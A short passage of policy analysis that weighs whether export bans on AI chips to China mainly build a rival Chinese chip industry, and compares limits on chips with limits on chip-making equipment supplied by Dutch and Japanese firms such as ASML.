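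The hardest objection to assess is that export bans encourage **rival chip industries**. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, its Chinese competitor Huawei gets a protected market where it can grow and improve its chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. In the long run, a strong Chinese industry would end the concentration of supply that makes compute controls possible.

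Selling the chips has a more immediate drawback, because the buyer gets the computing power at once. China also has good reason to build its own chip industry whatever Washington decides, since the United States could stop supplying it at any time. Limits on chip-making equipment address this problem better than limits on chips alone, because they slow China's chip industry as well as its customers. However, they depend on Dutch and Japanese companies, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.
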